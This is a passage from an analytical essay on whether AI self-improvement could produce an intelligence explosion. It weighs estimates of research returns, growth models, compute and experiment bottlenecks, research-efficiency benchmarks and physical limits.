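The threshold is also hard to notice, because r can change. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling. If the rule applies at every step, the first doubling takes 12 months, the sixth and seventh take under six months each, and the twelfth takes about two and a half years. r reaches 1 after the sixth doubling, when the software is 64 times as good as at the start, and the only sign is that the doublings stop getting shorter. r has to fall eventually, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of those must be the best.

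Even if r stays above 1, each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, as Ord emphasises. At r = 2, the eighth doubling takes about a month and the ninth would take about three weeks. If every doubling requires a new model, and nobody can train and test one in less than a month, growth becomes exponential from then on. The software would still improve 4,096-fold a year, but it would no longer approach infinity at a finite date.

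### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives the fullest version of the sceptical case. He divides the singularity hypothesis into three parts: the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents, its growth will accelerate as the agents improve themselves, and the growth will last long enough to cause a fundamental break in human history. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claims about growth.

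How long self-improvement lasts matters as much as how fast it is. Advocates usually have in mind machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years would take twenty. Thorstad says this is why most authors assume faster-than-exponential growth, but he warns that such growth often stops. A well-known 1960 paper fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026, but the population that year is a little over eight billion.

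He gives five reasons for doubting that the growth will happen:

1. The hypothesis is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Physical laws and limited resources constrain growth.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing resources behind it.

Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean that a claim has a low prior probability, and he considers even sustained exponential growth a very strong assumption. Such growth is rare in general, but it has a precedent in computing, where the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 25 doublings in fifty years. Hyperbolic growth over a similar range would be much more unusual, so his demand for evidence is more reasonable in that case.

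Bottlenecks and physical limits concern inputs other than ideas, such as energy and factories. The two remaining reasons bear directly on r.

### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and then each catch takes hours instead of minutes. In one of his examples, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In another, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

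Thorstad's example closest to AI is the computer chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more labour and money into it. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem. They may handle a large body of knowledge better than people do, but the easy discoveries would already have been made.

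Walsh, like McDermott, points out that gains that halve with each generation never exceed a fixed total. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a "complexity brake", in which each step towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, takes up Allen's idea in *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects models to become central to AI development but thinks friction will weaken the self-improvement loop, because adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition.

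There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. If S = E^r, steady growth in quality requires exponentially growing effort for any value of r, including 2 or 5. Research productivity, which Bloom defines as growth per unit of effort, would therefore fall in every row of the table above, including the rows that end in infinity.

The chip figures imply a high r. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is slightly more than four doublings. Over the same 43 years, a transistor count that doubles every two years doubles more than 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of chip capacity, so r was about 5 if cumulative effort grew as fast as annual effort. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, and nothing else had limited progress, growth in Thorstad's own example would have been explosive.

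Returns in the wider economy look far worse. Bloom and colleagues found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, and they estimate the returns at about 0.32. The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" describes both chips and the wider economy. The prospect of an intelligence explosion depends on whether returns in AI software are closer to those in chips or those in the economy as a whole.

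### Linear progress from exponential inputs

Thorstad could accept all this and reply that growth in transistors is not growth in intelligence. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, he argues, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which many readers will find hard to believe. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, the computing power applied grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

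Whether improvement in the two games accelerates depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. A gain of about 120 points doubles a player's odds against a fixed opponent. The best chess programs gained about 43 points a year up to 2006, so their Elo ratings grew linearly while their odds grew exponentially, doubling about every three years. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and both the odds of winning and METR's time horizon are such measures.

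These measures don't refute him, because the odds are no better a measure of chess skill than Elo. A feedback loop requires better AI to do proportionately more research, and the shape of a graph isn't enough to show that it does.

The version with S avoids the difficulty by measuring efficiency. If the same chips can run twice as many researchers of the same ability, research effort has doubled on any measure. But as Ord points out, this version describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He treats it as a rough lower limit, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Thorstad could still reply that a billion competent researchers do not amount to a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

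### Bostrom's eighteen months

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom depends on the same two points. If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance (the effort each unit of improvement takes) stays constant, Bostrom's equation gives only exponential growth. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine with twice the intelligence takes half as much effort to improve by one more unit.

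When the machine does all the work of improving itself, its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current level. If that curve reaches infinity after 18 months, the first doubling takes 9 months and the second takes four and a half. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold about half a day before the 18 months are up.

Thorstad gives slightly different figures for Bostrom's example, with a first doubling after 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain within 17.9. These figures fit a version in which people keep working alongside the machine. Before crossover, their constant effort doubles the machine's intelligence every 18 months. At crossover, the machine contributes as much effort as they do, and its contribution then rises with its intelligence. If I is the machine's intelligence, set to 1 at crossover, its growth rate is proportional to I(1 + I). Intelligence then doubles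 in 7.5 months and also reaches infinity after exactly 18.

Bostrom cites Moore's law to support the assumption that recalcitrance falls. He reasons that if roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, each unit of improvement must have taken less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold and that intelligence does not double whenever hardware does. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

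The first correction changes less than Thorstad suggests. The effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort behind each unit. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell to less than a hundred-thousandth of its earlier level. With that correction, growth would be proportional to intelligence to the power 1.8 instead of 2, which still reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on the second correction, the claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware. That claim is plausible, but it depends on the units used to measure intelligence.

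Thorstad is more convincing on Bostrom's other grounds for expecting low recalcitrance. A machine may well improve quickly when it gets more data or hardware, or when it is simplified after starting as a brain emulation, but none of these is a reason to expect rapid gains to continue over many orders of magnitude. Thorstad regards the possibility that AI is one clever insight away from superintelligence as a restatement of the hypothesis, not evidence for it.

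### When output can buy more researchers

Economists also have another reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find. In the model with S, the stock of chips is fixed, so all growth in effort has to come from better software. In a whole economy, output can also pay for more machines, which produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) showed in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that the combined loop can be explosive even when returns to research are far below 1.

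In their model, output is A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which includes AI systems once they can replace human workers. The exponent β determines how much output rises when capital doubles and technology stays the same. If β is 1, twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much. Doubling research investment also raises A in the long run, by a factor of 2^0.32 using Bloom and colleagues' estimate.

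Growth is hyperbolic if the two exponents add up to more than 1, which happens when β is above 0.68. With β at 1, doubling everything multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The economy can then more than double its investment, so the next round is faster. With β at 0.6, doubling everything multiplies output by only about 1.9, so growth gradually fades. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true value is probably close to 1, since a second factory with its own workers should produce as much as the first.

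Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how fast the economy could grow with no new ideas. They assume that computing power stays at 2023 prices and that running an AI with the abilities of an average American worker costs about $15,000 a year in computing. If the economy invested more than about a fifth of its output, it could still grow by over 30 per cent a year by building more AI workers and more capital for them to use. They put the chance of such growth by the end of the century at about even, but warn that this requires extending the models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

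The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is a direct rebuttal that calls the result a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions. In the simplest growth models of this family, growth fades if an exponent is slightly below 1, and output goes to infinity if it is slightly above 1. The essay also argues that the figure of 0.32 would probably fall towards zero if AI researchers multiplied without a major technological breakthrough.

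The rebuttal's other main objection is that returns in one industry need not add up to returns for the economy. A pizzeria might use its revenue to keep becoming more efficient, but eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about making pizza may not help with making hamburgers.

Erdil and Besiroglu's result holds for any β above 0.68, which leaves some room for error, so the charge of knife-edge assumptions is too strong. Exponential growth is the knife-edge case in these models, because it needs the exponents to add up to exactly 1. The doubt about 0.32 is more serious. If that figure fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9, and a modest shortage of anything that investment can't buy, such as land, could push β below 0.9.

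The same essay nevertheless says that an intelligence explosion is coming, with much faster progress in science, but its author struggles to imagine an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year for long. Thorstad takes nearly the opposite view. He rejects only the claim about intelligence and sets aside claims about faster economic growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. He also notes that models such as Davidson's already include diminishing research productivity. He worries that even a slow decline becomes large when it compounds over many cycles, and no model fitted to past data can show that the rate of decline will stay the same across many orders of magnitude.

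### Estimates of r

Estimating r for AI software requires knowing how fast software quality and research effort grow. If both triple every year, quality doubles each time effort doubles, so r is 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared the pace of improvement with the growth of research effort in several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers in each field as a proxy for effort. Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which puts r above 1. The uncertainty is wide, and when Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled such an explosion later that year, they used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

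Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arrived at about 1. They took one estimate that the efficiency of training methods triples every year. The staff of the leading companies has been growing two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assumed that effort triples too. But they also list other estimates of software progress, and these give very different values of r if effort still triples:

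| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process of making a model | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole process of making a model | 2.1 |

As the table on doublings shows, ten doublings would take many centuries at one end of this range and about three years at the other.

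It is no better known how fast research effort has grown. Company headcounts include people who do no research, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending between staff and computing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. If the models' work counts as research effort, effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, and the same software progress implies a lower r.

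Ord doubts that better data could settle the question, though it would help. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress, and measurements cover only a short stretch of it. He treats a value above or below the threshold as limited evidence for or against an explosion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more hopeful. It calls for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which nobody has found yet but which would predict from early measurements when self-improvement levels off.

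### How strong is the loop today?

An r of 1 would sustain growth only if doubling software quality also doubled research effort. That may be true once AI does all the research, but people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used the Epoch capability index to estimate separately how software quality affects research effort.

On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling the efficiency of software adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, those points would have to double research productivity to keep growth from fading, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. Using companies' reports of their engineers' gains, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. A doubling of efficiency therefore raises research productivity by about half, which gives the loop roughly 60 per cent of the strength needed to keep growth from fading.

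They call the calculation rough, and it could err in either direction. Engineers' own reports of their gains tend to be too high, but the return per point seems to be rising, and the conclusion would change if it reached 15 per cent. The loop might also speed up only part of AI. Suppose that a program's running cost has two equal parts and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part becomes free, the program still costs half as much as before, and the spurt of growth ends. AI could also get much better at optimising software without getting much better at most other work.

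In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists described the calculation as a first draft. They considered reasons the loop might fizzle out but found none overwhelming, and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### What a fading loop could still do

A loop with r below 1 eventually slows down, but the one-time boost from automating research can produce a lot of progress first.

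If software efficiency has been doubling every 12 months and automation then multiplies the research effort by ten, the next doubling takes 1.2 months. If r is 0.8, each later doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. The first year contains six doublings, the second three and the third nearly two. The doubling time returns to about 12 months after four and a half years, when the software is about 8,000 times as efficient as at the start.

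If r is 0.5, the same tenfold boost has much less effect. The first four doublings take 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months, and the fifth takes more than 12 months. The boost produces a sixteen-fold improvement in a year and a half.

The value of r therefore matters even to sceptics who agree that it is below 1. At 0.8 the outcome might well count as an explosion in Good's sense, since science would have moved far faster than ever before, even though the process would have been fading from the first month. Thorstad's hypothesis requires accelerating growth, so it would be false in both cases.

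### Naam's curves

The technology writer Naam (2026) brought these arguments to a wider audience in September with *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology has. But he concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the work.

Naam argues that impressive gains in AI's scores translate into much smaller gains in real research, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues for the strength of the self-improvement loop, but reaches a far more pessimistic conclusion. On their figures, the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong for self-improvement to accelerate rather than fade.

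Part of the argument from diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure capability. Each equal gain on the Epoch index takes several times as much computing power as the last, so returns seem to fall steeply. Cunningham and colleagues rescale the same data by raising e to the power of the index. Doubling the efficiency of software then multiplies capability about ninetyfold, and returns seem to rise steeply. A curve that flattens on a graph of test scores is therefore poor evidence that self-improvement will fade.

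This objection doesn't apply to Naam's figure of five to ten. The strength of the loop compares research effort at the start of a cycle with research effort at the end, so it doesn't depend on the scale used for capability. Anyone disputing the figure has to dispute the measurements, especially of how much research each gain in capability makes possible.

Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating has held up less well. Six weeks later, METR's report on Anthropic estimated that progress there had about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI assistance. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) suggests another possible cause of faster model releases, the growth of a $10 billion industry that sells training tasks to AI companies. Any acceleration that comes from more spending is not evidence of a stronger loop. But agents also help produce the training tasks,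 so the effects of spending and AI assistance are hard to separate. Even a doubling in speed is compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, published in October, Naam (2026) accepts that many agents working in parallel can solve more problems in less time. He argues that they do much less to expand the range of problems AI can solve, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. This challenges the model with S, which treats a thousand researchers working for a day as equivalent to one working for a thousand days. Past estimates of r already allow for some duplication of work among human researchers. But copies of a single model may think more alike than people do, which would make r lower for them than the historical record suggests.

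### Patel's answers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion published on 24 November, Patel (2026) concedes to the sceptics that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He still thinks recursive self-improvement will work, because AI research is one of the fields in which a machine can check its own progress.

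Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work is in defining a good measure of progress. A company needs costly data and training environments to turn a vague goal into something a model can pursue without cheating. Patel answers that good measures already exist. The basic one is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one purpose often turn out to be useful for many. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation.

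On data, he cites a study he funded that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers do without needing expertise in other subjects. An AI that could do their job could do this work too, so the finding favours Wu less than it might seem to.

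These answers are a good reply to the claim that AI can't supply the research effort. They are less relevant to how much effort each further improvement will take, which is what Thorstad and Naam mainly dispute. Even a machine that measured its progress perfectly could need more effort for each gain than for the one before.

Patel predicts that AI researchers will make as much progress in one year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years. In the example with a tenfold boost and an r of 0.8, the first year also brings six years' progress at the old pace, but the second brings only three. The year Patel expects could therefore happen whether the loop is fading or accelerating, and the following year would be better evidence of which is true.

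## Bottlenecks in computing power, experiments and the physical world

Patel's year of rapid progress assumes that research speeds up about as much as the researchers do. But researchers, human or artificial, spend part of their time waiting. A training run can take weeks, a laboratory has a limited number of chips, and cells in a dish take time to divide. Someone who expects returns to research to stay high can still doubt that AI will progress rapidly, because faster thinking does not shorten these waits.

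### How a slow part limits the whole

Suppose machines take over a share f of the work in a project and do it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. A one-year project then takes 1 − f years, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In practice machines also take some time, so the last column of the table assumes that they do their share ten times as fast as people did.

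| Share of the work that machines do | Speed-up if they do it instantly | Speed-up if they do it ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 10 |

Bottlenecks delay acceleration and concentrate it near full automation. A laboratory might need years to automate half of its work, and this would at most double its pace. Automating 90 percent of the work would make the laboratory at most 10 times as fast as it was originally, and automating 99 percent would make it at most 100 times as fast.

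If machines take over another tenth of the original work every year, the speed-up after t decades is 1/(1 − t), the hyperbola Walsh used to illustrate a mathematical singularity. Here an argument against a sudden explosion leads back to something like a sharp threshold, when machines take over the last slow task. This threshold does not depend on matching human intelligence in general, and it need not be sharp. If machines take over half of the remaining work each year, the speed doubles every year and no year stands out. If they are only ten times as fast as people, automating the last tenth of the work less than doubles the speed.

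Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2017 model by Aghion and colleagues in which AI could in principle replace people in finding ideas, but the sectors hardest to improve still limit growth. It contrasts this with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

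The severity of the bottleneck depends mainly on how quickly the slow share shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many tasks, with the share that only people can do falling as AI improves. If each doubling of AI technology halved that share, the limit of 1/(1 − f) would double as well. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which better AI doesn't automatically supply.

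### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

The 1/(1 − f) rule assumes that the slow part of the work is fixed. In AI research, much of the slow part is running experiments, and researchers can sometimes run fewer by choosing them more carefully or testing ideas on small models. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here it is roughly the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power.

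If computing power for experiments (K) and research labour (L) have equal weight, the usual formula is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose both inputs start at 1 and only labour grows:

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
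| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, the rule behind Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to double Anthropic's pace. At σ = 0.5 it matches the 1/(1 − f) rule with f = 0.5. Any elasticity below 1 caps research effort, but at 0.9 the cap is so high that it might not matter for a long time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns to research. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if better algorithms speed up further progress so much that a fixed human staff could also have set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

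They then estimated σ from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace computing power.

Their alternative model gave the opposite answer. It assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

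The data are too weak to decide between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The first estimate is not secure either, because it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line. Even so, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would let research effort grow about 300-fold before reaching the ceiling.

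The question was still open a year later, when *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) called the evidence mixed. Based on limited data, it suggested that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments need little computing power, but they may reveal little about what works at full scale.

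Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applied the same concern to METR's assessment of Anthropic. He used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour with the same chips, but only twice the labour if the company also doubles its research computing. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add computing power as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting that growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so it can't be used to test whether there is a ceiling. But if Tadepalli is right, part of the speed-up at Anthropic would disappear in an intelligence explosion limited to existing chips.

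Automated researchers also use chips that their experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the computing power that runs AI researchers from that used for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of any of these, or of human labour or data, could weaken the self-improvement loop. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers only by leaving fewer chips for their experiments, unless the researchers come to need less computing power.

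### Getting more from each experiment

If AI learns more from each experiment than people do, it can make more progress with the same chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this directly. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and training language models. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. They also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

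The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the weaker of the two final scores. GPT-4, from 2023, had an efficiency of 0.03. Among the leading models, efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

The final scores, by contrast, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. One possible reason for the difference is that progress on a task slows towards the end of a run. If the expert's last 20 hours bring only a small improvement, a slightly better model can match the expert's result in half the time without reaching a much higher final score. An efficiency that doubles every three months may therefore overstate how fast models are improving at research.

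The benchmark also offers some evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and it cost 53 per cent more to run, though the confidence interval for the gain includes no improvement. In a separate test, models had to predict the score an experiment would produce. A researcher who could do this perfectly would not need to run the experiment. Models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030.

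These tasks are easier to automate than research at a leading company. They fit on one chip, and scoring a solution usually takes under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not require invention.

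In Greenblatt's formula, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently makes research about 1.45 times as fast. That gain is useful but far from an explosion, so the trend matters more than the current level. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and the probability that better research judgement alone could sustain an explosion rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

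*TasteVal* gives models the problem to work on, but choosing problems is also part of research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This method penalises good ideas that nobody published.

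Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar gap in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If people still have to choose the questions, the time they take will limit the speed of research, however quickly machines do the rest.

### Small training runs and scarce computing power

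In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that better methods can produce much of the progress that people usually attribute to more computing power. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

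According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training. A commenter there pointed out that it covers most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could keep speeding up even if training runs grow only a little.

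Kaplan's figures are evidence against a bottleneck in *training* compute, but they are much weaker evidence about *experimental* compute, because a company may need many experiments to learn how to train a good model cheaply. Kaplan himself called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But modest training runs also make full-scale experiments cheaper. If a company's research computing grows while its training runs stay about the same size, it can run more experiments near the frontier, which would ease the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model.

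Some algorithmic progress may depend on training runs getting bigger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a model design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in one 100,000 times as large. A company that discovers such a design and then scales up will credit the algorithm with a gain that the company could not have achieved on its old chips. A software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would not include that extra gain.

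In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company triples its training compute in a year and measures an efficiency gain of slightly more than threefold. Without the extra compute, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Correcting for this would lower the estimated returns to research by about a quarter, enough to bring a central estimate of 1.2 below 1. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, when training runs have had little time to grow. He wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

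### Experiments outside the computer

Kevin Kelly, who doubts that minds can be ranked on a single scale, also doubts that thinking alone produces much progress. He calls the belief that it does "thinkism". He argues that a superhuman mind could read everything written about how cells age and still not know how to stop the aging, because many of the necessary facts are not in the literature. Somebody has to run experiments to find them, and living things take time to respond.

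*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that chooses which ideas to test. A more intelligent agent picks the best available idea more often, but each test takes the same time regardless of who chose it. An agent that deliberately picks the best idea 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks at random, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 per cent of the time. An agent that always picked the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time in the digital version, where a test takes one unit, and in 902 units in the physical version, where a test takes 100.

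The cap of nine follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence. His agents can't invent a quicker test, run a hundred tests at once or answer a question from existing data. Nine is also a large speedup, enough to fit a century of work into about eleven years. The simulation is more convincing when it shows that progress can remain slow in absolute terms, despite a large advantage in intelligence, if every test takes months.

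How much these bottlenecks matter depends on how much people have failed to learn from the evidence they already have. According to *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, superintelligent AI might speed up research only threefold if research mostly advances through small successes that each inform the next. If people routinely miss breakthroughs that their data would support, the speedup could be a thousandfold. General relativity is an example of the second case, since the observations of the time did not require it and it might have come much later without Einstein. Drug development is closer to the first, because nobody can deduce a new drug's side effects.

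Forethought points out that if research took a few years to produce technology, the delay would postpone a period of very rapid progress but not prevent it. For example, a five-year drug trial delays a treatment by five years, but a thousand trials can run at the same time. Delays matter more when each discovery depends on the result of the last, because every round then takes at least as long as the delay. Evidence about this is scarce.

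AI research is mostly digital, and Luuk accepts that fast digital tests weaken his argument. AI software could therefore improve explosively while medicine and manufacturing lagged years behind. That would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but the wider transformation of human affairs that "singularity" suggests would come later and more gradually.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected in his 2012 commentary on Chalmers's paper that intelligence is embodied, meaning that it depends on constant interaction with the world through senses and movement. He argued that it therefore can't grow inside a closed machine that resembles a brain in a vat. He also held that intelligence is distributed, and expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technology.

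Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, designers can build them in. They could put the AI in a robot surrounded by other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might halt an explosion, because values require a rich environment. Chalmers answered that an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem.

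The reply shows that embodiment doesn't rule out machine intelligence, but it doesn't settle how fast an embodied machine could improve. A robot that learns by handling objects has to wait for physical events to happen at their normal speed. A simulation can run faster, but its designers have to know enough about the real world to simulate the relevant parts accurately. If new generations of AI needed long experience of the physical world, Heylighen's objection would be another reason to expect a slow step that limits overall progress.

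### Physical and computational limits

Walsh objects that speed does not amount to intelligence. Adapting an idea from Vinge, he says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence. It has less force once a machine can already do research, because running the machine faster would speed up its research. The time it spends waiting would then limit the gain.

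Walsh also points out that the laws of physics limit any thinking machine. No signal can travel faster than light, for example. Intelligence may also have less obvious limits, which he compares to Dunbar's number. This estimate, based on the brain sizes and social groups of primates, suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships.

A limit matters to this debate only if it is close to what people or machines can do now. Signals in the fastest human nerves travel at about 120 metres a second, some 2.5 million times slower than light. The speed of light will eventually limit computers, but it doesn't explain why they should stop near the human level. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, but he also sees no reason to assume that the limit is far above us. Physics can therefore rule out infinite intelligence, but it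 doesn't settle whether machines could become a thousand times better than people at research.

His argument from computational complexity concerns problems that become much harder as they grow. If the time needed to solve a problem doubles with every added item, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024. Exponential growth in computing power then brings only steady growth in the size of problem it can solve. For some problems, called undecidable, no program can give the right answer in every case, however fast it runs.

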